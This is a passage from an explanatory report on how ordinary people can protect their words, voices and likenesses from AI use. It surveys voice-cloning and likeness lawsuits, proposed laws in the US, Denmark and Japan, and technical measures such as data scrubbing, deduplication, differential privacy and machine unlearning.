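Other people who are not famous have since made similar arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) reports on a proposed class action led by a former high school teacher in California. She says the genealogy company used teachers' and students' names and likenesses to promote its subscriptions, although they had no connection to the company. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed part of the suit but found the claims for misappropriation of likeness plausible.

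### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers hired them through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Sage asked what her recordings were for, and the customer said they were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. Lehrman's customer promised to use his only for internal, academic research. Sage received $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

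The customers were allegedly a co-founder and an employee of Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech. In July 2023 the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. They traced the voice to Lovo, which was selling it as "Kyle Snow", and then found Sage's voice on sale as "Sally Coleman". Lovo said it had permission and that sales of both voices were negligible.

Judge Oetken ruled in July 2025 on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Oetken's opinion doesn't establish what Lovo did.

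| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's agents had promised limited uses in the Fiverr chats |
| Trademark (false association) | Dismissed | The voices were the service on sale, not a brand |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly described the voices as clones |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo used part of it in a presentation to investors |
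| Copyright, use in training | Dismissed, with leave to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not prevent imitation of its sounds |
| Sections 50 and 51 | Survived | A clone can count as use of a person's voice |
| State consumer protection | Survived in part | Lovo allegedly promised customers rights it could not give |
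| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and did not properly show damages |

Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. Lehrman and Sage's trademark claim failed because customers paid them for narration, and the actors did not show that their voices worked mainly as brands. That reasoning applies even more strongly to people outside show business, although the law professor Rebecca Tushnet notes in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that even a non-celebrity's persona can in principle be a mark. Oetken also worried that if voices were trademarks, an established actor could sue a new actor whose natural voice happened to sound similar.

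Copyright in a sound recording covers the particular sounds recorded. Federal law expressly allows another person to make a new recording that imitates those sounds, and Oetken applied the same rule to software. He allowed Sage's claim over the investor presentation because the presentation included part of her actual recording.

This left the law that New York had passed because of Abigail Roberson. Lovo argued that it did not cover digital copies of living people's voices, since in 2021 legislators had written a separate section for digital replicas of the dead. Oetken replied that New York's courts had already treated computer-generated images of living people as "portraits", so the legislature did not need to mention them again. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Changing the actors' names to Kyle and Sally did not help Lovo, because anyone who recognized the voices would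 still recognize the actors.

The deadline was a greater threat to the claim. A person must sue under section 51 within one year of first publication, even if she doesn't know about it. Lovo had published the voices well over a year before the suit, but its system kept producing new clips, and Oetken thought it plausible that each new use restarted the one-year period. This may not help Joanne if an advertiser makes one clip with her voice and leaves it online. If her sister finds it fourteen months later, Joanne may already have lost her claim.

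Another limit, according to Tushnet, is that New York's law mainly concerns advertising, while much of the harm to voice actors may come from the product itself, which customers buy instead of hiring them. She doubts that selling the product counts as "trade" under the New York cases. Oetken relied largely on Lovo's promotional articles, tutorials and investor presentation.

The plaintiffs filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the case, then filed for bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Lehrman and Sage have helped establish that New York law can cover a cloned voice, but they may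 never collect much money.

### Writers' names in Grammarly

The writing tool Grammarly launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. Its AI suggested changes to a user's draft and presented them as inspired by named writers and scholars, who had not agreed to take part. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the names ranged from Stephen King to "more obscure academics".

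The investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026 under the publicity laws of New York and California. According to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, one suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. A journalist who followed that advice could lose her job, and Angwin said that the deception could end her career.

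Superhuman had announced earlier that day that it was withdrawing the feature. Its chief executive apologized and accepted that experts had reason to worry about misrepresentation, but said the legal claims had no merit. As of June 2026, Law360's case page for *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) still listed the filing as the latest news and showed no ruling.

The obscure academics in this case are the most relevant to Joanne. They have professional reputations, but few strangers would buy software because of them. Their names still made the advice look more expert. If the class action succeeds for them and not only for Stephen King, it will support the view that using a person's name can itself show that the name has value. It will help less with cloned voices, because Grammarly displayed people's full names, so nobody has to prove whom it meant, while a person whose voice is cloned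 may have to prove that the voice is theirs.

### A radio host and NotebookLM

David Greene, a former presenter at National Public Radio, sued Google in California in January 2026. He says the default male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, copies his own. Journalists and NotebookLM users had told him about the resemblance. Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026) reports that Google called the suit "baseless".

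Google first tried to have a federal court treat Greene's case as a copyright dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) rejected this on 23 July. The judge reasoned that Greene objected to NotebookLM's voice, and that any copying of his broadcasts was only a means of producing it. Copyright does not cover a voice, so the case went back to state court. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that Greene's claims would fail even if the facts he alleged were true. Greene must still prove that the voice is his.

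The federal order relies on *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which a car company hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in an advertisement. Midler won, but the appeals court limited its ruling to deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice. It also held that "voice" in California's statute meant a person's actual voice, which Ford hadn't used. In *Greene v. Google* (Greene, 2026), Greene tries to meet the court's standard by describing himself as a renowned personality whose programmes reach millions. Joanne can't claim that her voice is widely known. Unless a court treats an AI clone as her actual voice, the state that protected Angel Frolicker's name and picture could leave Joanne's voice unprotected.

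Most plaintiffs in these AI cases were already publicly known or used their voices professionally. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) describes similar claims by book narrators and others. The Tokyo Ticker's *Your voice is not a genre* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts has let musicians continue suing the music generator Suno over songs that users request by typing an artist's name. Lehrman and Sage are the least famous of the main plaintiffs, but even they could attach statements from industry professionals who recognized their voices. Judge Oetken mentioned "ordinary citizens who may fear the loss of dominion over their own identities", although none was a party to the case.

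### Four claims for Joanne

Joanne's chances of success depend much more on what somebody takes from her than on how much she is hurt. The table assumes the court has jurisdiction over whoever took it.

| What somebody makes | Right of publicity | Other claim |
|---|---|---|
| An invented woman who recites the swimming video | Fails | Copyright in Joanne's words |
| A paraphrase of the forum post that names nobody | Fails | Probably none |
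| An advertisement in her cloned voice | Good in New York, doubtful in Ohio and California | Possibly false light |
| A fake recording that nobody uses to sell anything | Usually fails | Defamation or false light, if what it says is false and harmful enough |

The copied monologue matches Ali Palmer's situation. The invented woman has another face, voice and name, so the copier has not used Joanne's identity in the legal sense. A copyright claim is more promising. Lehrman and Sage read scripts for their customers, but Joanne chose her own words and recorded them, and copyright protects wording as well as sound. She would have to register the video before suing. If she registered it only after the copying began, she could usually recover just her actual losses and the copier's profits, which may be small.

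If the thief keeps her footage and voice and changes only the face, she has both kinds of claim in principle. But according to the California order, copyright law displaces a voice claim when the entire performance that someone took is in a copyrighted recording. A judge might therefore tell her to sue for copyright infringement instead, which she can do as long as she filmed the video herself.

If a chatbot paraphrases a woman's story of loss, she has almost no legal claim. Copyright does not protect the facts of her loss, and publicity law does not cover a story told without her name, face or voice. This is an odd result, because she might mind a chatbot retelling the worst day of her life far more than a stranger borrowing her account of a swimming lesson. But a right to control every retelling would also let her control how another woman on the same hospital ward tells her own story,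 which has many of the same facts.

Joanne's claim is strongest against the advertisement. She can win in New York without being known to the public, as *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984) shows. In that case, an advertisement for a cellulite treatment used a photograph of a woman and her small daughter bathing, seen from behind. The woman's husband recognized them, and the state's highest court ruled that this was enough for the case to go to a jury. By the same reasoning, Joanne could call her sister and the drivers at her depot to testify that they recognized her voice.

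She would also need to show a use in New York, although she lives in Ohio. Judge Oetken accepted online advertising as such a use where it was aimed at a national audience that included many New York customers. New York's law would not cover a supplement seller who advertises only in Ohio.

Finding someone to sue may be harder than proving the claim. Anonymous sellers can disappear, and federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity rights count as intellectual property. In 2021, one court held that they do and allowed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, to pursue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her picture. A company that only supplies the cloning software is in a different legal position from Lovo, which kept the actors' voices in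 its own catalogue and advertised them.

Finally, suppose a colleague uses a clone of Joanne's voice to fake a recording of her insulting the drivers, and sends it round the depot as a joke. The New York and Ohio publicity statutes don't apply, because they require a commercial purpose or something close to it. California's court-made right can cover a use to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", but amusement at work is a weak example of such an advantage. She would have to rely on defamation or false light. Both depend on what the recording says, so she may have no claim if it only makes her say something silly.

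### Free speech and dignity

Requiring a commercial purpose protects free speech. Reporters, biographers and comedians constantly use people's names and likenesses without permission. If everyone could forbid this, a politician could stop a critical documentary and a former husband could stop a memoir. Opponents of a broader right add that it would work largely through threats, because small publishers and websites would often remove lawful material to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

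*Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) shows the force of this objection and a weakness in treating identity as property. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb disposal expert, believed that the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on him, and sued its makers under California's right of publicity. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred his claim. The judges distinguished Sarver, "a private person who lived his life and worked his job", from the human cannonball, who had invested in an act.

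The outcome seems right, because people should be able to make films about a war and the soldiers in it. But the reasoning suggests that a person who has never tried to profit from her identity has less to protect than one who has, and someone who values her privacy could easily think the opposite.

Those who base the right on dignity reply that money was never the main point. Roberson, for example, had no modelling career to lose. Oetken quotes the New York court in *Cohen* as saying that the statute was designed to protect a person's identity, "not merely a property interest". On this view, a person should decide how others use her face and voice, even if nobody would pay for them.

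The reply is strongest when a fake makes a person appear to speak. Sarver can answer a film about him in his own voice, but a realistic clone of Joanne makes people somewhat less likely to believe her when she answers. People who want to criticize her can do so without using her voice. Advertisers have an even weaker case, because the First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all.

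Appealing to dignity is less helpful in cases of satire, because a comedian may need to imitate a voice to make the joke, and public figures can sincerely say that ridicule offends their dignity. A reasonable rule would forbid realistic fakes that people are likely to believe and allow those that an audience can recognize as commentary. But this rule is incomplete, because a fake of Joanne weeping at her depot would humiliate her even if it were labeled, and it would contribute to no public debate.

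### New rules in Washington, Copenhagen and Tokyo

The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic, computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. It would protect every individual, famous or not, even when the replica is not used in an advertisement. It has exceptions for news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody. A living person could license her replica but not sell the right itself, and a licence could last at most ten years. These limits would partly address the danger that, if voices are treated as property, people with little bargaining power will sign theirs away for good.

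The bill was still a proposal in March 2026, when the Authors Guild asked Congress to add protection for authors' names. Without that addition, it would do little for Angwin, since Grammarly used names and text, not faces or voices. The bill would cover Joanne's voice in the supplement advertisement and probably in the depot prank, but not the copied monologue or the paraphrase. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill, arguing that its system for removing replicas would push platforms to take down lawful speech. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

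Denmark's government took a similar approach in a draft amendment to the country's copyright law, published in July 2025. The draft would give everyone a right against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without their consent, lasting until 50 years after death. It has exceptions for satire and parody, and would protect performers' performances separately. The proposal is copyright law only in form, because ordinary people would not have to create anything to be protected. The right also does not depend on commercial use, so a Danish Joanne could object to the depot prank.

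In Japan, a famous plaintiff has won recognition for the voice. Kenjiro Tsuda, who acts in popular animated series, sued TikTok over an anonymous account that used what he said was an AI copy of his deep voice to narrate urban legends. *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* reports that the account had at least 188 videos and about 210,000 followers. TikTok's side called the narration a "generic male voice", according to Automaton's *Seto Kaiba and Kento Nanami voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sues TikTok*.

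On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court accepted that a voice can have legal protection, the first such ruling in Japan. KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* quotes the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, who called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". That applies to anyone's voice, but the infringement she described was an obvious attempt to exploit the commercial appeal of the voice of the claimant, Tsuda, and Japanese publicity rights protect people whose identity attracts customers. The court dismissed his demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed.

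TikTok's defence would work much better against a private individual. Viewers knew Tsuda's voice from television and had often remarked that the narrator sounded like him. If the account had copied a bus dispatcher's voice instead, viewers would not have been able to say whose it was.

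## Protections applied before and during training

A private person can sue only after somebody has used their words or voice, but a developer can protect them earlier by leaving their material out of the training data, altering it, limiting how much a model learns from it, or trying to remove its influence after training.

### Opt-outs and what they leave behind

Most major chatbots still train on consumers' conversations by default, Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Claude once trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, but since September 2025 it has trained on everyone's unless they opt out, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

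Opting out applies only to future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that if a user switches the setting off, the company stops using their old and new chats in future training runs, but the old chats stay in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. LinkedIn has the same rule, according to Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025). If Joanne opts out a month after telling her assistant about the pregnancy, that chat may already have been used in training.

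Public posts get less protection than chats. Reddit licenses its users' posts for AI training, and Surfshark (2026) notes that it gives users no way to opt out. The operator of an independent forum like the one Joanne uses can add a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it, and Joanne can't add one herself.

In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from websites connected to those accounts. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) reports that after an outcry Meta postponed the change to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products, though the terms are still broad. People in the UK and EU can object to Meta AI using their information. Cole, whose accounts are American, made the option appear by routing her connection through London,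 but she still could not object through the form.

### People in other people's posts

Suppose Joanne writes her swimming teacher a thank-you note, and the teacher puts it on the school's website and connects the site to Instagram. The teacher has accepted Meta's terms, but Joanne hasn't and may not know they exist.

Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025), in *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of them living in the EU, about Meta's plan to train on their posts. Only three were even somewhat aware of the plan. In the objection form it offered in 2024, Meta warned that it might still use information about people who objected, or who had never had an account, if they appeared in someone else's picture or caption. One participant considered a photo of herself with her mother and grandparents and decided her own permission wasn't enough: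 "it involves other people and they're not being asked."

Asking everyone wouldn't be practical either. If Joanne's sister writes that she drove all night because her sister had lost a baby, the story belongs to both of them. A rule that let either one forbid it would stop people from writing about their own families. But the sister chose only to tell her friends. A platform could let people mentioned in a post object to its use in training without making the author take it down. However, it would first have to find the posts that mention them, which is difficult when a post doesn't name the person, as in Joanne's case.

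### Can people consent to outputs nobody has imagined?

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that even a person who is asked, and agrees, can't consent to everything that follows. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they give three reasons:

- A person can't foresee the outputs. A voice actor may allow recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also make that voice endorse a politician or give financial advice.
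- A person can't properly take consent back, because the data has already shaped the model's parameters.
- By agreeing, people may help to build systems that later limit their choices or speak in their name. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the autonomy trap.

Consent given once, before training, can be useful, but it needs some control over outputs to back it up. People can validly agree to things whose results they can't foresee. A woman who publishes a memoir doesn't know who will quote it or why, though she knows roughly what readers do with books. A voice actor might allow recordings to be used for audiobooks but not for endorsements. That condition is clear, but nothing in the training makes the model keep to it.

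In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 scenarios each in which someone shared their chats. Consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable to them. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. The finding about recipients does not fit the theory of contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters. The researchers suggest that respondents may have disliked the sharing regardless of who received the chats.

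### Training without consent in Europe

European law often doesn't require consent for the use of personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use the data, and AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest". This lets them use data without people's consent when they have a genuine need for it and people's rights don't outweigh that need. People can object afterwards.

The Irish regulator has handled this case by case. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the regulator that it planned to train AI on European members' data. According to DPC (2025), LinkedIn then used less data from a shorter period, explained the opt-out better, and added filters for sensitive material such as posts about trade unions. The regulator saw no need to intervene further for now, but stressed that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training.

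The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI in July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a developer has a much stronger legal case if it filters the data, replaces names with pseudonyms, publishes lists of what it scrapes, offers opt-outs and limits memorization. On this view, the technical measures described below help determine whether the training is lawful.

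EU governments want to add an Article 88bis to the GDPR that would allow companies to develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they still opposed this in April 2026, but they agreed on the article in October. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies already use personal data this way and that the article would settle a legal dispute in their favour. The campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" and reads it as presuming that a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers. The article isn't law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027.

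### Removing names

Before training, a developer can run a program that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and replaces them with labels. Suppose Joanne's post ends like this:

> We lost our daughter on 6 November at nineteen weeks, on Alder Ward at Mercy Creek. My sister Dee drove over from Lima. I'd sent out the 5 a.m. buses that morning. At least they validated my parking. Five stars.

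A scrubber that makes no mistakes would turn it into this:

> We lost our daughter on DATE at nineteen weeks, on PLACE at PLACE. My sister NAME drove over from PLACE. I'd sent out the 5 a.m. buses that morning. At least they validated my parking. Five stars.

Any driver at the depot would still know who wrote the story, and any regular on the forum would recognize the joke. The studies of re-identification found the same problem with masked interviews. The scrubber could also delete the buses, the nineteen weeks and the parking, but that would remove the story itself.

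Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, measured how little scrubbing protects facts of this kind. They generated 5,000 records of imaginary patients and added 100 records that each contained a planted secret, or canary, in the form of a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib". Some canary records appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the records, then measured the probability each model assigned to the made-up drug when given either the preceding text of the record or a question about the patient.

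The researchers scrubbed the records with Privacy Filter, a tool from OpenAI, where several of them work. It replaced names and addresses with identical labels but left the drugs, because a drug isn't an identifier. The models generally leaked the drugs about as much as they did without scrubbing. One model did slightly worse on the combined privacy ranking after scrubbing, perhaps because the labels made the rest of each record easier to learn.

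Scrubbing personal details from training data takes few resources and helps protect against leaks of details such as phone numbers. But removing every name from web text would also remove public facts, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. The developer therefore has to decide which names are private, and a program often can't tell from the page.

### Removing duplicates

A model is more likely to memorize text that appears more than once in its training data, so developers try to keep only one copy. The simplest programs compare whole pages and delete exact repeats. Others search for long passages that match word for word, or for pages that are nearly the same.

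Removing duplicate text from training data makes models much less likely to reproduce it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that if a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues reported that removing duplicates cut the output of memorized text to about a tenth. Unlike most privacy measures, deduplication also improved the models, because they didn't waste training on repeats.

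To find near-copies, a program can split each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate

similarity = (runs that both pages contain) / (different runs in the two pages together)

The program might treat pages that score above 0.8 as copies. Suppose Joanne's post has 400 words, which makes 396 five-word runs, and a humour site copies 120 of those words into a page of 900. The pages share 116 of their 1,176 distinct runs, so the similarity is about 0.1 and the program keeps both. A search for long identical runs would catch the passage unless the site had changed a word here and there. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models can memorize text from such approximate copies too.

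Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of Joanne's post in the data, and it wouldn't remove a hundred differently worded complaints about the same ward.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with Joanne's post and once without it. Differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ. Training involves chance, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models with different probabilities. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

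Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any outcome can become because of one record. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases where that limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one random record out of a million would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with an ε of zero and a δ of one in a million.

One can read ε as a limit on what an observer learns. Leaving δ aside, studying the model can multiply the odds that Joanne's post was in the data by at most e^ε. If the observer started out thinking there was a 1 per cent chance, this is the most that the chance could become:

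| ε | Odds multiply by at most | 1% chance rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 97% |
| 20 | about 485 million | almost 100% |

The usual method, called DP-SGD, changes how each training step works. Normally a computer works out how a batch of texts should shift the parameters and applies the average shift. With DP-SGD it works out a separate shift g for each text and measures its length, ‖g‖. If this is greater than a fixed limit C, it shrinks the shift to that length:

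g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Clipping limits the shift from each text to a maximum length, C. If C is 1, a shift of length 6 from Joanne's post is cut to a sixth of its size, while one of length 0.7 stays the same. The computer then adds up the clipped shifts and adds random noise to every parameter, in proportion to C. Clipping prevents any single text from moving the model far, and the noise hides the small movement that a text can still cause. A running calculation tracks the total privacy loss over all the training steps.

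Unusual texts tend to produce the largest shifts, so clipping affects them most. This protects Joanne, but the model also learns less about anything only a few people write about. The noise makes everything harder to learn, which developers can partly offset by using enormous batches, but these take much more computation.

### What the guarantee covers

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, though its 1 billion parameters made it small even then. Its theoretical privacy guarantee is strong, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data.

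The protection made VaultGemma less capable. Google rated its quality as roughly level with ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. On a standard set of trivia questions, it scored 11 per cent, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored about 40 per cent.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 770 words. It doesn't apply to a person. If ten sequences contain Joanne's writing, the definition has to be applied ten times over, once for each sequence added or removed, and the factors multiply:

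e² × e² × … × e² = e²⁰

Her ε is therefore 20, which is almost no guarantee, as the table above shows. Her δ also rises, to nearly 1 per cent. Ten sequences is not many for someone who has posted on a forum for years, and other members' posts that quote her also count.

This is a worst case, and real leakage can be far lower. Zhao and colleagues used DP-SGD with an ε of 8 for each record. For a patient whose record appeared 64 times, that gives an ε of 512, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. Yet the models leaked little about those patients. They also predicted new records less well than models trained with most of the other methods. The low leakage is encouraging, but it was measured only in particular tests, and differential privacy is meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on which tests are run.

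A developer can instead protect everything one person wrote as a single record. A company that trains on its own users' chats can do this because it knows which account each message came from. For text from the open web, the developer would first have to work out that saltmarsh9 and the Joanne Tully who reviewed a blanket are the same woman, which she doesn't want anyone to do. The guarantee would still not cover her sister's posts about her.

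Developers can also apply DP-SGD only to fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues did this with a 20-billion-parameter model, training only a small part added to it. This approach protects the fine-tuning records but not the posts in the original training data.

### Training on rewritten stories

Another approach is to replace each text with an invented one that teaches the model similar things. Zhao and colleagues had language models rewrite every patient record before training. When told only to paraphrase, the models left the name, address and made-up drug in the researchers' example unchanged. In a second instruction, the researchers told the models to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional one.

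The second version gave the best balance of privacy and performance among the methods compared. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten records predicted new records almost as well as models trained on the originals, and leaked much less. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, leakage stayed low even for records that appeared 64 times. More capable rewriters generally protected privacy better, presumably because they were better at identifying distinctive details. The main drawback is that every record has to pass through a language model before training.

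The same instruction might turn Joanne's post into one by a baker who lost a son at twenty-one weeks and wrote, "At least the coffee was free." Nobody at the depot would recognize Joanne, and a model could still learn that grieving people make jokes about bad service. But it would also learn from a loss that never happened. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay, and the rewriter replaces "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a real cancer drug, although it had been instructed to keep the record clinically coherent. A few such changes may not matter, but a model trained on millions of them could pick up false medical associations.

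The method also carries no mathematical guarantee. A rewriter can easily spot a made-up drug name, but Joanne's post is recognizable from a combination of ordinary details. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmasking the Secret Code* how much results depend on the choice of canary. They fine-tuned models to rewrite e-mails and planted four-digit codes in the examples. When the draft e-mail included the code, the models could copy it and hardly memorized it, even after many repetitions. When the draft did not show the code and the models had to supply it, a few repetitions could be enough for them to memorize it.

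Whether a canary left a trace also depended on the other canaries in the data. In one model, codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but no trace when every code appeared twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result in one test is poor evidence of low risk in another. What protected the drug names may therefore not protect a story.

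A developer that wants a privacy guarantee can first train a text generator with DP-SGD, have it write new posts, and train the final model only on those. Nothing anyone later does with the new posts can weaken the guarantee. However, the unit of protection stays the same, and the noise added during the generator's training makes the posts less like what people write.

### Making a model forget

All of these measures have to be in place before the model learns from Joanne's post. If she objects afterwards, the surest remedy is to remove the post from the training data and retrain the model from the beginning, which is very expensive for a large model.

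A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed to remove someone's data. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove one post, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. But if Joanne wants 20 posts removed and they are scattered at random, the developer will have to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, so together they may perform worse than one model trained on all of it. Pistilli and Trevelin call SISA promising but note that such methods are hard to run at scale.

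Most research on machine unlearning therefore tries to adjust the finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Training made "parking" more likely after "At least they validated my", and gradient ascent makes it less likely again. Done on its own, this soon damages the model's English, so developers combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep. The computer adjusts the parameters to minimize

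(error on the text to keep) − λ × (error on the text to forget)

where λ sets how hard to push. Other methods train the model to give a bland answer instead, or disrupt its internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

Ideally, nobody could tell a model that had been made to forget a post from one that had never seen it. Maini, Feng and colleagues built a test of this in *TOFU* (2024). They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, tried to make the models forget some of the authors, and compared the results with a model that had never trained on those authors. None of the methods they tried was effective.

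A model may also still contain information it appears to have forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. The unlearning had therefore mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

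In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining. They rounded each parameter to four bits, a common way of making models cheaper to run. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of that knowledge before the rounding and 83 per cent after it. This is probably because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding cancelled the changes.

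These studies are two years old, and newer methods may hold up better. Still, a developer should try to recover Joanne's post from the model before telling her it is gone. Anyone who has already downloaded the model will still have the old version.

### Erasure under European law

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent or successfully object to its processing. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Deleting a post from a training dataset is simple in principle. Whether the right also applies to the trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

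Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. The data protection authority in Hamburg argued in 2024 that it doesn't, so a person can demand changes to what a system does with the model but not to the model itself. The Irish regulator put the question to the EDPB (2024). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the board answered that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous, and that regulators have to assess each model, including how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Draft guidelines from July 2026 add three tests of anonymity, which Europrivacy lists as no isolation of a record, no linkage and no inference. A model that could continue Joanne's post word for word would probably fail the first test.

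Anthropic's position is closer to Hamburg's. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models "do not store text like a database" and that people may ask for deletion, but that their rights over training data are limited and the process is complex. Models don't store text as a database does, but the extraction studies show that they can still reproduce some passages. Anthropic also trains Claude not to repeat personal details from its training data. Like the weaker kinds of unlearning, this changes what the model outputs but may leave the details in its parameters.

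The French regulator recommends that developers retrain their models from time to time without the data of people who have objected, unless this would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, given the money and energy it takes, especially for open models without a business behind them. But developers often replace their models anyway, and leaving a person's data out of the next one adds little expense. This may be the most that Joanne could get in practice. The current model would stay in use for months, and the exclusion would help only if the developer also found the copies of her post.

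Regulators can also order companies to delete models built with unlawfully collected data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the owner of the photo app Ever delete algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A regulator is unlikely to order a company to delete a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one forum post, so this threat mainly discourages companies from collecting data unlawfully on a large scale.

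To have saltmarsh9's posts erased, a European in Joanne's position might also have to convince the company that she is saltmarsh9.

### Material supplied after training

None of these protections affects what a system receives after training, such as a page it retrieves, an entry in its memory store or a recording of someone's voice. Joanne's assistant could mention her pregnancy in a letter even if the developer had trained its model with an ε of zero. The better a speech generator has learned from other people's voices, the more its clone of Joanne's voice will sound like her.

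## Protections applied when output is generated or published

A company can still protect Joanne after the model is trained. It can choose which of her memories go into a prompt, influence what the model writes, check the text before anyone reads it, and remove what somebody has published.

### Sorting an assistant's memories

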